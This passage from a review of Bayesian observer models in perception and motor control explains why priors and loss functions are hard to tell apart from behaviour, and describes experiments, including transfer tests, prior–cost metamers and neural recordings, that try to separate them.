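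The fits worked much better for speed perception. The reference observer had a prior that fell steeply with speed, and she judged six speeds from 0.5 to 12 degrees per second at two contrasts, with noise of 0.2 at high contrast and 0.4 at low contrast. The fits recovered the steepness of the prior accurately, even when the model allowed her to be wrong about her own noise, although in that case they underestimated the noise she believed she had at high contrast. When the true prior was flat, the recovered prior was flat too.

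The two contrasts probably explain part of the difference, since the sensory noise was the same throughout the timing task. The model's treatment of lapses may also help, because an observer who answers from her prior whenever her attention slips gives the researcher direct samples of it. Real participants may not do this. Acerbi and colleagues also turned the original forced-choice experiment into an estimation task and assumed that participants would not learn its distribution of speeds, while acknowledging that real participants quickly do. The result supports the recovery of slow-speed priors in principle, but it does not show that the forced-choice data were sufficient.

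### Responses that fall short

The inverted Gaussians leave out the cost of effort, and observers in that family ignore their motor noise when choosing an action. Straub and colleagues wanted to account for both, but then the best action usually has no formula. A computer has to search for it numerically for every measurement and every candidate observer, which makes fitting very slow.

They trained a neural network, a program with many adjustable weights, to approximate the optimal observer. It takes a measurement and the observer's prior, noise and loss parameters, and outputs an action. During training, the computer draws possible stimuli from the posterior and possible movement errors from the motor noise, calculates the average loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it, so the optimal actions don't have to be known in advance. Training took ten minutes, and a fit to 60 trials then took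 about ten seconds. For squared error, where a formula gives the optimal action, fits using the network recovered the parameters as accurately as fits using the formula.

They used it to study people whose responses fall short of the target. In one simulation the prior had a median of 4.47 and a log-scale SD of 0.17, the sensory noise was 0.22 and the motor noise 0.23. The observer minimised squared error with a weight of 0.71 on overshoots and 0.29 on undershoots, which made her aim about 9% lower than she would with equal weights. An observer with equal weights but a prior median of about 3.84 would aim just as low after every measurement. In the fits, the asymmetry and the prior median therefore traded off along a ridge.

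Across 100 simulated participants with true prior medians between 2 and 5, the typical error in the recovered median was about 0.3 when the researcher knew the loss was squared error. It was about 0.6 when the loss had an unknown asymmetry, and 0.9 when it included an unknown cost of effort. Fixing either the loss or the prior median at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

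Straub and colleagues tested the value of a second noise level on the cost of effort, using the loss from the ball-throwing example, β × (r − s)² + (1 − β) × r². They set β to 0.9, the prior median to 1.5, the prior SD to 0.2 and the motor noise to 0.15. With logarithmic scales, the best action is

β × (prior median)^(1 − w) × (measurement)^w × a constant that depends only on the noise levels and the prior SD

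where w is the weight on the measurement, 0.8 when the sensory noise is 0.1 and 0.5 when it is 0.2. At one noise level the data therefore fix only the product of β and a power of the prior median. At noise 0.1, an observer with no effort cost and a prior median of 0.89 behaves exactly like the simulated one. At noise 0.2 her responses would be 15% shorter.

With 45 trials at each noise level, the fits recovered both β and the prior median with what Straub and colleagues call good precision. With 90 trials at either level alone, the uncertainty was larger and the two estimates were more strongly correlated. By the formula, no number of extra trials at one level would have separated them. The single-level estimates stay finite because Straub and colleagues restricted β to between 0.5 and 1, so at noise 0.2 the ridge runs from a prior median of 1.2 (β = 1) to 4.9 (β = 0.5).

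Responses have a log-scale SD of 0.17 or 0.18, so with 45 trials at each of the two levels, the mean at each level has a standard error of about 0.026. Even if the researcher knows all the SDs, the standard errors are still about 12% for the prior median and 0.04 for β. The true β of 0.9 is then a little over two standard errors from 1, so 90 trials would barely be enough to show that effort matters to this participant.

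The same method gave mixed results on real data from three earlier experiments. Straub and colleagues compared seven loss functions and showed one example participant from each task.

| Task | Targets | Example participant | Comparison of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a bean bag | 3 to 11 feet | Too far for near targets, too short for far ones | Asymmetric squared error slightly ahead |
| Sliding a virtual puck by holding a button | 1 to 5 metres | Slightly short | Inconclusive |
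| Producing a force | 10 to 160 newtons | Quite accurate | Absolute error plus effort fits best |

The bean-bag thrower's inferred prior was close to the true average distance, 2.15 metres. The puck data left the prior very uncertain. The formula suggests why the force participant's inferred prior depended so heavily on the loss. An accurate participant puts little weight on the prior. If that weight is 0.05, the prior median must be 2.7 times as high to offset a change in the loss that shortens responses by 5%. Priors are therefore hardest to recover from the participants who perform best.

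The conference poster *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026) extended the analysis to various published data sets. The best-fitting loss was always asymmetric, never squared error, and usually included a cost of effort. In most tasks the inferred priors matched the actual distribution of stimuli, which is some reassurance that errors in the loss had not distorted the inferred priors. However, the abstract doesn't report how much better the asymmetric losses fit, and the poster confirms that priors and effort costs are hard to separate without several noise levels.

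A fitted effort cost may also reflect a tendency to aim short. The loss β(r − s)² + (1 − β)r² equals (r − βs)² plus a term that depends only on the stimulus and so doesn't affect the best response. With β = 0.9, a person who dislikes effort therefore behaves exactly like one who doesn't mind it but aims at 90% of the distance, perhaps because she has misjudged how far a given swing sends the bag. Extra noise levels can distinguish either of them from a person with a low prior, but cannot distinguish the two from each other.

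### Flexible priors and a fixed loss

Other researchers let the prior take almost any shape and assume the loss function. Manning and colleagues also build priors from Gaussians. To limit the number of unknowns, they let only the weights vary. They either centre every Gaussian on zero and fix the widths, or spread the Gaussians evenly and fix both centres and widths. They simulated 1,000 estimates from an observer whose prior had very heavy tails and another 1,000 from one whose prior had two peaks. In both cases the recovered prior closely matched the true one.

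The simulated observers minimised squared error and the fitted model assumed the same loss, so these tests show how well the method recovers a prior when the loss is right. Manning and colleagues leave other losses out of scope. If a real participant disliked overshooting, a flexible prior could account for much of the effect by shifting towards smaller stimuli, and nothing in the fit would look wrong. Manning and colleagues do warn that their fast approximate formula for forced-choice data makes the recovered prior or noise slightly too narrow. They suggest using it to choose stimuli during an experiment and doing the final analysis with the slower exact calculation.

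Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, fitted a model with flexible priors to real participants' responses. Fifteen people completed 3,000 trials each. On each trial they saw a flash, heard a beep, or both at once, and then either clicked on the location or said whether the two came from the same place. The model specified the prior and the noise by their values at 12 positions from straight ahead to 45 degrees, joined by a smooth curve. It assumed that both were symmetrical and that, moving out from the centre, the prior never rose and the noise never fell. It also assumed that people report the posterior mean, which fixes the loss function.

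The recovered noise was lowest straight ahead and levelled off towards the side, and the recovered prior had a sharp central peak and broad tails. Liu and colleagues then replaced the flexible curves with simple formulas. For the trials with only a flash or only a beep, three combinations fitted about equally well:

- noise that rises towards the side, with a prior that mixes a Gaussian and a sharper Laplace peak
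- the same noise, with a prior that mixes two Gaussians
- constant noise, with the Gaussian and Laplace prior

On those trials alone, a sharp enough prior could almost make up for the wrong noise. When Liu and colleagues fitted all five tasks together, the first combination was clearly the best. The tasks with both a flash and a beep use the same prior and noise in a different calculation, so an error in the prior no longer cancels an error in the noise.

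A second ambiguity is why people's estimates drifted towards the centre for flashes but not for beeps. Flashes covered 40 degrees and beeps only 30, so Liu and colleagues proposed that people stretched the range of sounds to match, which would cancel the prior's pull towards the centre. The fitted stretch was 1.40, close to the predicted 1.33. They acknowledge that a nearly flat prior for sounds would also explain the responses on single-sense trials. Their model cannot easily test that alternative on the other tasks, because judging whether a flash and a beep share a source requires one prior for both.

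### Why better statistics did not help

When people cannot do thousands of trials, it is tempting to use what earlier participants showed. Samuel Gershman proposed this in 2016 for models of how people learn from rewards. A researcher fits the model to one data set, takes the distribution of the fitted values as an *empirical prior*, and uses it to pull later estimates towards typical values. (This is the researcher's prior over the model's parameters, which has nothing to do with the observer's prior over stimuli.)

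Ridges are common in such models. Spektor and Kellen describe a participant from an earlier study whose choices in a gambling game fitted two accounts equally well. Either he had a good memory and chose impulsively but consistently, or he had a poor memory, chose inconsistently and paid more attention to losses than to wins.

They find a similar problem in *prospect theory*, a model of risky choice in which losing x pounds has a value of −λ × x^α. Here λ measures how much more losses hurt than gains please, and α measures how quickly the pain levels off. In an invented example of the ridge, a loss of £20 has a value of −31.4 both with λ = 2.25 and α = 0.88 and with λ = 2.86 and α = 0.8. The two curves stay within 6% of each other for losses between £10 and £40, so a researcher needs either a much wider range of losses or a great many choices to tell them apart. Earlier researchers dealt with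 the problem by assuming that α is the same for gains and losses.

Spektor and Kellen tested Gershman's empirical priors on simulated participants whose true parameters they knew. They modelled the simulations on 166 people who had each made 100 choices between two options with different chances of a reward. The priors did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the truth, and the method was fragile when the prior did not match the simulated population.

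Spektor and Kellen give two reasons why Gershman's priors did not reliably improve recovery. The priors limit each parameter separately, whereas on a ridge the problem is how two parameters vary together. They also come from fits that had the same ridge, so they contain the same errors. Spektor and Kellen then built a fully Bayesian version that took the relations between parameters into account, and applied it to prospect theory. This did not reliably improve recovery either. Small changes to the experimental design did improve it, and they conclude that the main problem was that the choices contained too little information.

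Pooling is still useful when the experiment is informative but each person has done too few trials, because the group data can keep individual estimates from taking extreme values by chance. Pooling does not resolve a ridge in the likelihood, because every participant's data lack the same information.

### Checks before trusting a fit

The most useful check is to simulate participants with the planned number of trials, fit them exactly as one would fit real people, and compare the estimates with the true values. One simulated participant is not enough, because a ridge may be short for some parameter values and long for others. Straub and colleagues used 100 sets of values. It also helps to start each fit from several points because, as Manning and colleagues warn, a fit can get stuck at a local optimum.

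Simulating and fitting with the same loss tests only whether the method works when its assumptions are true. A researcher who plans to assume squared error should also simulate people who dislike overshooting or effort, fit their data with squared error, and check which prior is recovered. This shows in advance how large a difference between two groups' recovered priors must be to rule out a difference in their losses as the explanation.

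After fitting, researchers should plot the uncertainty in pairs of parameters, because separate intervals can hide a ridge. In the timing example, a sensory noise of 0.08 and a motor noise of 0.07 each look acceptable separately, but a participant with both would have responses about 10% less variable than those observed in the short range. If the ridge ends where the researcher's allowed range ends, as it did with β, the data have not determined either value. Estimates that scatter along the ridge by chance will also make it look as if participants with less sensory noise have less steady hands.

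Researchers should report the prior recovered under every loss that fits about equally well. For the bean-bag thrower, the prior stayed close to the true average distance whichever loss the researchers assumed, so the claim that this person had learned the distances does not depend on the choice of loss. For the force participant, the recovered priors differed so much that the best-fitting one is weak evidence of what that person expected.

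## Changing the prior or the loss to test whether observers hold them separately

Refitting the same responses under several losses shows how much the recovered prior depends on the assumed loss. Researchers can also vary how often each stimulus occurs or how heavily each error is penalised, and measure how the responses change. These experiments can address whether researchers can infer the prior and the loss separately, and also whether the participant has a separate prior and loss at all.

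The observer in the first distance example reports 0.8m + 2 after a measurement of m metres. She might do this by combining her prior with the measurement and weighing the cost of errors. But a person who had judged thousands of distances, and heard the right answer after each one, could learn to say 0.8m + 2 directly, without knowing how common each distance is. Researchers call a rule that maps measurements to responses a *policy*. Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) note that people can perform almost optimally by other means, so the success of a Bayesian model does not show that they carry out the full Bayesian computation.

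Whether an observer holds a prior and a loss separately and whether a researcher can recover them from behaviour are questions that can have different answers. Mr Smith has a definite belief about his wife's operation and a definite stake in it, but a theorist cannot separate them from his bets. Conversely, a researcher who assumes squared error can recover a unique prior from the policy 0.8m + 2 even if the observer learned that policy by rote, in which case the prior would describe her policy rather than her beliefs.

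### Controlling the errors people experience

Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert measured a loss function in *The loss function of sensorimotor learning* (2004). They varied the skew of people's error distribution and inferred the loss function from how people's average performance changed.

Skew is informative because the best place to aim then depends on the loss function. Suppose three out of four throws land where a person aims, and the fourth lands 4 centimetres to the right. If she aims x centimetres to the left of the target, she misses by x on most throws and by 4 − x on the rest. Under absolute error she should aim straight at the target. Under squared error she should aim 1 centimetre to the left, which puts her average throw on the target, and with an exponent of 1.5 she should aim 0.4 centimetres to the left. The calculation is the same as for the observer who had learned a two-peaked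 prior, but here the researcher sets the two peaks, and the person sees both every few throws.

Körding and Wolpert found that the loss grew roughly with the square of the error when errors were small, and significantly more slowly when they were large. Rare, large errors therefore influenced people less than a squared-error loss predicts. A loss with an exponent of 8, like the one that fitted the orientation data, would have given those errors more influence than squared error does.

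In the example, an asymmetric loss could produce the same aim as a low exponent. A person who minimises squared error, but minds a miss to the left three times as much as a miss to the right, would also aim 0.4 centimetres to the left. If the stray throws landed on the left instead, she would aim 2 centimetres to the right, whereas a person with a symmetric loss and an exponent of 1.5 would aim only 0.4 centimetres to the right. Researchers should therefore skew the errors both ways, especially since the losses that Niehues and colleagues fitted to movement data were always asymmetric.

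This method measures a loss without showing that the person represents one. Suppose the person just shifts her aim after every miss. If each correction is proportional to the error, her aim will settle where the average error is zero, which minimises squared error. If every correction is the same size, it will settle where misses to the left and right are equally common, which minimises absolute error. Corrections that level off as errors grow would make her appear to use the loss that Körding and Wolpert found, even if she never evaluates a loss.

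### Controlling the feedback and the stimuli

In the timing experiments mentioned earlier, Acerbi and colleagues varied both the distribution of intervals and the feedback. After each trial, a bar on the screen showed how far the response r was from the true interval s. Under "standard" feedback, the bar showed the error, r − s. Under "skewed" feedback, it showed the error divided by the response, (r − s)/r, so holding the button 100 milliseconds too long produced a smaller displayed error than letting go 100 milliseconds too early.

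A person who minimises the square of the displayed error should respond differently under standard and skewed feedback. If her posterior has a mean of 800 ms and an SD of 80 ms, her best response under standard feedback is 800 ms. Under skewed feedback, it is the posterior mean plus the posterior variance divided by the mean, or 800 + 6,400/800 = 808 ms. If she ignored the feedback and cared about her error as a percentage of the true interval, she would aim for about 784 ms. Acerbi and colleagues compared models with these different losses and found that people took account of the feedback they received.

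But the responses alone could not have shown this. Under skewed feedback, the best response is the same as the posterior mean of someone whose prior is multiplied by the interval s. A person who ignored the feedback and minimised squared error, but believed that longer intervals were more common, would give identical responses at every noise level. With six equally frequent intervals between 600 and 975 milliseconds, this person would have to believe that the longest was 1.6 times as common as the shortest. Acerbi and colleagues could compare groups who had experienced the same intervals with different feedback, so they knew how the feedback differed. The expected effect is small, though, at about 1% of the interval in this example.

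Changing the distribution had a more obvious effect. In one block the six intervals were equally frequent, and in another the 675-millisecond interval occurred on 7 of every 12 trials, which lowered the average interval from about 788 to 731 milliseconds. Responses became shorter in general, and those near 675 milliseconds also moved towards it and became less variable. Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that practice might explain the lower variability, since people received more feedback at that interval, but point out that the movement towards 675 suggests a Bayesian process.

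Varying the range of intervals also lets researchers compare decision rules. In a task known as *ready-set-go*, six people saw two flashes and then pressed a key to reproduce the interval between them. The intervals came from a short range (494 to 847 milliseconds), an intermediate range (671 to 1,023) or a long one (847 to 1,200). A spot turned green if the response was close enough. Researchers fitted three models to the responses, each with two free parameters, for sensory noise and motor noise. In the first model, the observer ignores the prior and reports the interval that makes the measurement most probable. In the second, the observer reports the posterior mode, and in the third, the posterior mean.

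Suppose the measurement is 800 milliseconds and the likelihood is Gaussian with an SD of 80. The three models then predict the following estimates.

| Range the person has learned | Ignores the prior | Posterior mode | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (494–847 ms) | 800 ms | 800 ms | 763 ms |
| Long (847–1,200 ms) | 800 ms | 847 ms | 896 ms |

The model that ignored the prior could not explain why people responded differently to the same interval in different ranges. The model that used the posterior mode predicted too little bias and too much scatter. The model that used the posterior mean matched both the bias and the scatter for every participant, which favours squared error if people had learned the ranges exactly and if these three rules are the only candidates. Other rules are possible, though. For example, someone who wants the spot to turn green as often as possible, and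 gets credit for any response within 60 milliseconds of the true interval, should respond to the 800-millisecond measurement in the short range with 787 milliseconds, which is between the mode and the mean.

For each range, the posterior-mean model reduces to a single S-shaped curve that turns measurements into estimates. People might calculate that curve from a prior, or they might have learned its shape directly. They had about 500 practice trials in each range, and participants in the other timing experiments had at least as many, so a person could have learned the same curve by trial and error.

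### Changing a part after learning

Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian argued in 2009 that near-optimal performance is a weak test of whether people carry out Bayesian computations, and proposed *transfer* as a stronger one. The researcher lets people learn a task, changes one part of it, and looks at their responses before they can learn the new task. Someone who holds the prior, likelihood and loss separately can combine the new part with the old ones immediately, while someone who has only a policy needs more practice.

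Suppose the distance observer has learned to minimise squared error, and the researcher then announces a penalty for each metre of error, three times as large for overestimates as for underestimates. Her best report is now the 25th percentile of her posterior, which is 0.67 posterior SDs below the mean. After a measurement of 16 metres, she should lower her report from 14.8 to 13.6 metres. If dim light doubles her sensory noise, her posterior is wider and she should lower her report by 1.9 metres instead of 1.2.

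After such an announcement, it would be revealing if observers lowered their estimates more in dim light than in bright light on the first trials, without feedback, because only a person who knows how uncertain she is can work out how much to subtract. Aiming lower is not enough to pass the test, since anyone can understand that overestimates are now penalised more and subtract a metre from every answer.

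Researchers can test a prior in the same way by changing the kind of response. In one experiment, people learned a distribution of locations while estimating position with a movement, then compared pairs of stimuli in a forced-choice task. If the brain stores a prior as knowledge about the world, the same prior should guide both kinds of response. But the priors recovered from the choices were consistently broader than the distribution people had learned. The researchers concluded that priors learned through movement strongly resemble policies.

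Another possible explanation is that the noise differed between the two tasks. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* reports that people's judgements of number become less precise as the range of possible numbers widens, and that this relation differs between estimation and discrimination. Suppose an observer has a prior SD of 4 metres, and a noise SD of 2 metres when she estimates and 1.5 metres when she compares. Her weight on the measurement in the comparison task is 4² / (4² + 1.5²), or 0.88. A researcher who assumed a noise SD of 2 metres in both tasks would infer a prior SD of 5.3 metres from that weight, although the observer's prior had not changed. Measuring the noise separately in each task would prevent this mistake.

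Full transfer would also have been weak evidence that observers hold the prior separately. A person who had learned the policy 0.8m + 2 could apply it to both stimuli and pick the higher result, and she would appear to use the same prior in both tasks. The test is more demanding when the second task also has a new noise level, because the old policy is then wrong.

Priors that people bring to the laboratory may transfer between tasks better than priors they learn there. When people judged the familiarity of faces in one task and picked the odd one out of several faces in another, the recovered priors differed greatly between people but were the same across tasks for each person. People learn what faces look like over a lifetime and use that knowledge for many purposes, whereas the participants who learned a distribution of locations had used it for only one.

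Whether people use a prior can also depend on the question they have to answer. Humans and monkeys judged whether an image had moved while their eyes were moving. When they gave continuous judgements, they relied more on their expectations as uncertainty rose, as a Bayesian observer should. When they gave categorical answers, they relied more on their expectations as uncertainty from the eye movement rose, but less as uncertainty from a noisy image rose. A model that learned to sort measurements into categories, without estimating what had caused them, could explain this difference. Collecting only one type of answer would have led to a different conclusion about whether people were Bayesian.

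Confidence reports are another kind of transfer, because the observer has to use the same beliefs for a different purpose. The conference abstract *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information* describes an experiment on whether people's confidence reflects their prior as well as their sensory noise. If it reflects only the noise, confidence reports will not separate the prior from the loss. For example, if the three listeners who shared a criterion ignored their priors when reporting confidence, they would all report a 75% probability of a tone when the evidence just reached the criterion.

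### Switching between equivalent pairs

A transfer test changes the best policy, so every observer eventually has to adapt, and the researcher has to decide whether they adapted quickly enough to count as Bayesian. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, instead kept the best policy the same. In colour vision, *metamers* are physically different lights that look identical. A *prior–cost metamer* is a prior and loss function that together have the same best policy as another such pair. The rescaling proof shows how to construct any number of them.

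In this kind of experiment, a person practises with one pair of prior and loss until her responses settle, and the researcher then switches to the other pair, for which the same policy is best. If she learned that policy by trial and error, she has no reason to change it, since no adjustment would reduce her average loss. But if she holds a prior and a loss separately, both are now wrong, and she has to learn the new frequencies from the stimuli and the new losses from the feedback. Unless she learns them at the same rate, her responses will drift away from the shared policy for a while and then return.

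The two distance observers who both reported 0.8m + 2 illustrate this. Suppose a researcher trains one person on the first observer's prior and loss (a mean of 10 metres and plain squared error), then switches her to the second observer's (a mean of 14 metres and less weight on errors for farther targets).

| What she has learned since the switch | Her policy | Average response to a 15 m target |
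|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.8m + 2 | 14.0 m |
| The new prior only | 0.8m + 2.8 | 14.8 m |
| The new loss only | 0.8m + 1.2 | 13.2 m |
| Both | 0.8m + 2 | 14.0 m |

The temporary error shows that she is using a combination of prior and loss that the researcher never trained. Its direction also indicates which of the two she learned first.

Sohn and Jazayeri applied their approach to two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian theory. The interval timing results supported a Bayesian learning strategy, in which people build internal models of the prior and the loss. The results did not support that strategy for *visuomotor rotation*, in which a person reaching for a target learns to compensate for a cursor that moves at an angle to her hand.

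The timing result supports the view that people represent the priors over intervals recovered from their behaviour. For rotation, a fitted prior may only summarise how people learned to correct their movements. The tasks may differ because people in a rotation task can use the error on the screen to correct their next movement, and so improve without learning how common each rotation is. But two tasks are too few to show in general which kinds of learning involve a separate prior and loss function.

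A drift in the predicted direction is more conclusive than no drift, because it is hard to explain without some separate representation of the frequencies or the costs. A trial-and-error learner might start experimenting when she notices that the feedback has changed, but we would then expect her responses to become more scattered rather than shift consistently one way. If there is no drift, the observer may have only a policy, may not have noticed the switch, or may have learned the new prior and the new loss at the same rate. In the distance example, a person who has learned half of each change still reports 0.8m + 2, because the two changes cancel at every stage.

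The drift can be small even when the prior and the loss are learned at different rates. Suppose the proportion of the new prior still to be learned falls by 1% per trial, and that of the new loss by 5% per trial. The drift then peaks about 40 trials after the switch, at about 0.4 metres in the direction of the new loss. Her responses have an SD of 1.6 metres, so an average over 20 trials near the peak has a standard error of about 0.36 metres, and the researcher would need many participants or many switches to see the drift. The drift is easier to detect in dim light. With a noise SD of 4 metres, it is 2.5 times as large while the SD of the responses is only 1.25 times as large, so the same precision relative to the drift takes a quarter as many trials.

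Researchers can make a null result more informative by also changing the prior alone and the loss alone. If people adapt to a new prior within 50 trials but take 500 to adapt to a new loss, anyone who held the two separately should have drifted after a switch between metamers. A rescaled pair demands the same policy at every noise level, so the researcher doesn't need to know how noisy each participant is. Other pairs match at only one noise level, such as the thrower who minds the effort and the thrower who expects nearer targets. If the researcher misjudges a participant's noise, switching to such a pair will slightly change the policy the task demands, and even a trial-and-error learner will change her responses.

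All of this assumes that people adopt the costs the researcher sets. If a participant ignored the new feedback and kept minimising plain squared error, she would learn the new prior, and her responses would move to 0.8m + 2.8 and stay there instead of returning to the shared policy. The researcher should therefore keep testing until responses are stable.

### Looking for the parts in neural activity

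Recordings from the brain could provide evidence that behaviour does not, although they too need a theory linking them to the model. Sohn, Narain and colleagues (2019) recorded from the frontal cortex of monkeys that estimated time intervals from a short or a long range. While a monkey measured an interval, the combined activity of its neurons followed a curved path. If we project a curved path onto a straight line, points near its ends land closer together than points near its middle. Reading time off that line therefore biases estimates of the shortest and longest intervals towards the middle of the range, as in a Bayesian observer. Sohn and colleagues found the same effect in artificial neural networks they trained on the task.

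This is evidence that experience with a range of intervals changes how the cortex represents time, but it does not show that the cortex stores a prior separately from the loss. A learned policy would also look like a curve that converts measurements directly into good estimates, and two prior–loss pairs that require the same policy could produce the same curve.

In *How to test Bayesian models using neural data*, Lengyel, Shivkumar and Haefner (2025) address a related ambiguity. To test whether neurons represent a posterior, a scientist has to guess both what the posterior is about, such as the direction of motion or the strength of an image feature, and how neural activity represents probabilities. Researchers have mostly argued about how probabilities are represented while assuming what the posterior is about, and a different assumption can reverse their conclusions. Lengyel and colleagues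 propose first settling what the posterior is about.

Their metamers are different stimuli that produce the same posterior, not pairs of prior and loss. Suppose that, according to a model, certain neurons represent the motion of a central patch relative to its surroundings. A patch moving right at 5 degrees per second, with surroundings moving right at 2, has the same relative motion as a patch moving at 4 with surroundings moving at 1. If the two stimuli are equally reliable, they produce the same posterior under the model, so the neurons should respond to them in the same way. If the responses differ, the model is wrong about those neurons. Haefner (2025), in *Metamers and Mixtures*, stresses that this test requires no assumption about how neural activity represents the posterior.

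If the model passes, the researchers test the representation with a stimulus whose posterior is an average of the posteriors for two others. Suppose a neuron fires about 10 times for one of those two stimuli and about 30 times for the other. Its predicted response to the stimulus with the averaged posterior depends on how neurons represent probabilities.

- In a *neural sampling code*, activity at each moment represents one possibility drawn from the posterior. The neuron should fire about 10 times on half the trials and about 30 times on the other half.
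- In a *distributed distributional code*, average activity represents averages over the posterior. The neuron should fire 20 times on average, but its responses need not fall into two groups.
- In a *probabilistic population code*, the relation between activity and probability is not linear, so even the average need not be 20.

Lengyel and colleagues demonstrated their methods on simulated neurons, for which they knew the right answer. With real neurons, a metamer test can reject a model but cannot confirm it, because neurons that respond the same way to two stimuli for some other reason would also pass.

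The neural methods could be combined with prior–cost metamers, although Lengyel and colleagues do not propose this. When an experimenter switches a person from one metamer to another, the best response to each measurement stays the same but the posterior changes (in the distance example, its mean rises by 0.8 metres). Neurons that represent the posterior should therefore change their activity after the switch, while neurons that represent the planned response should not. If none of the recorded neurons changed their activity, the person might have only a policy, or the researchers might have recorded from the wrong part of the brain.

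## Whether every behaviour is optimal for some prior and loss

A person who has learned a policy by trial and error can respond exactly as a Bayesian observer would. Some researchers go further and claim that every policy is optimal for some prior and loss function. If so, no behaviour could count against the Bayesian account. Whether they are right depends on which parts of the observer model they hold fixed.

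Every behaviour is trivially optimal for some prior and loss if the loss function can be anything, so the claim is informative only once we fix the loss function. If an observer's loss is the same for every answer, including the correct one, answering at random is optimal. If the loss is 0 for the answer "seven metres" and 1 for every other answer, the observer should say "seven metres" for every target.

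### Rules that no prior can justify

Suppose the loss function and the noise are fixed and only the prior is free. One decision rule *dominates* another if its average loss is lower for at least one stimulus and higher for none. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. The *complete class theorem* is that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is either optimal for some prior or a limit of rules that are. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) traces a simple form of the theorem to work by Erich Lehmann in 1947 and Abraham Wald in 1950.

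The yes-or-no listener shows why the theorem holds. Suppose d′ is 1 and misses and false alarms are equally bad. We can plot each rule she could follow as a point, with its false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and its miss rate on the vertical axis. The points fill a region without dents, because she can choose at random between any two rules and so reach the points between them. The admissible rules lie along the region's lower left edge. Because the region has no dents, we can draw a straight line through any point on that edge with the whole region on one side, and the slope of the line gives a prior for which that rule is best.

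For the listener with a criterion of 3, accepting one more false alarm per hundred silent trials would prevent about three misses per hundred trials with a tone. If silent trials are three times as common as tones, this trade-off leaves the total number of errors about the same. A 25% prior probability of a tone therefore justifies her rule, provided both errors are equally bad. If they are not, the trade-off still gives her criterion but not her prior.

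| The listener says yes | Hits | False alarms | Prior probability of a tone that justifies this |
|---|---|---|---|
| when m is above 1.60 | 27% | 5.5% | 25% |
| when m is above 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| always | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| when a coin lands heads | 50% | 50% | none |
| when m is below 0.5 | 31% | 69% | none |

The second rule dominates the last two because it has more hits and fewer false alarms. If one rule does better than another both when a tone plays and when it doesn't, it does better on average under any prior.

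The same happens with distances. If an observer's measurement m has a noise SD of 2 metres and she always reports m + 1, her mean squared error is 5 at every distance. Reporting m would reduce it to 4 at every distance, so no prior makes m + 1 the best rule under squared error.

Reporting the measurement m is an admissible rule that no prior makes optimal, but it is a limit of optimal rules. With a Gaussian prior, the optimal weight on the measurement is 0.8 when the prior SD is 4 metres and 0.9975 when it is 40 metres. The weight approaches 1 as the prior gets broader but never reaches it.

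Reporting m + 1 can still be optimal under a different loss function or likelihood. An observer with a very broad prior would report it if her loss were proportional to the error, with underestimates weighted about 2.2 times as heavily as overestimates. She would also report it if she minimised squared error but wrongly believed that her measurements were a metre too short on average. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it holds the loss and the likelihood fixed.

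### The theorem in the free-energy literature

The *free-energy principle*, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is the proposal that organisms perceive and act to keep their sensory states unsurprising. Researchers who use it often cite the complete class theorem, sometimes without its conditions. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, state the theorem once for admissible rules and elsewhere for any behaviour. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* cites the theorem for the claim that for any behaviour there is a prior belief that makes it optimal. The observer who reports m + 1 is a counterexample to this claim, provided that she minimises squared error and knows how her measurements behave.

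Daunizeau and colleagues conclude that experiments may never be able to refute the hypothesis that the brain is a Bayesian observer, though they could still identify priors that predict behaviour well. They add that the prior and loss that explain a policy are never unique, which agrees with the rescaling proof. They propose that the experimenter commit to a family of priors and losses, put her own prior on the parameters, and compare the candidates by how well they account for the data. The candidates can include non-Bayesian observers, such as one who minimises the worst possible loss. The comparison can therefore show that another hypothesis explains the data better than the Bayesian one, even if no single experiment refutes the Bayesian one.

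They illustrate the method with a person who has to estimate the mean of a signal from as few samples as possible. Suppose each sample has a variance of 1, and her prior has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/λ, so it counts for as much as λ samples. After n samples her posterior variance is 1/(n + λ). If her loss is the squared error plus a cost c for each sample, she should stop when

n = 1/√c − λ

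A person with λ = 2 and c = 1/100 takes 8 samples, and so does one with λ = 5 and c = 1/169. The number of samples alone therefore can't distinguish a strong prior from a high sampling cost, but the person's estimates can. If the 8 samples average 3, the first person reports 2.4 and the second 1.85. If the samples average 0.1, they report 0.08 and 0.06, and any noise in the responses would hide the difference. Daunizeau and colleagues therefore suggest using strong signals.

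*Active inference*, the account of action based on the free-energy principle, does without a loss function. In *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) replace costs with prior beliefs about the states the agent will occupy. Costly states are improbable under these beliefs, and the agent acts to bring about the observations that the beliefs make most probable. In one of their simulations, a car must park partway up a hill too steep for its engine. The agent believes that it will end up in the parking place, and it gets no reward for parking there. It then infers the actions that would get it there, which include first driving up the opposite slope to gain speed.

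*Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, converts utilities into prior preferences by making the prior probability of an outcome proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. For a listener whose loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a miss and 3 for a false alarm, the prior probabilities are 71%, 26% and 3.5% respectively. These figures encode only her preferences and do not forecast her performance. Adding the same amount to all three utilities would leave them unchanged.

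According to Friston and colleagues, replacing costs with priors resolves, in one sense, the duality between prior and cost. But a researcher who wants to know what the listener believes about tones now has to separate two priors instead of a prior and a loss, because the listener still has a separate prior for how often tones play. If the listener expects tones on half of the trials and picks the answer whose outcome she expects to be least surprising, her criterion is 3. A listener who expects tones on a quarter of trials, and expects to be right 58% of the time and to make each error 21% of the time, also has a criterion of 3. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) treats recovering preferences of this kind from behaviour as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does.

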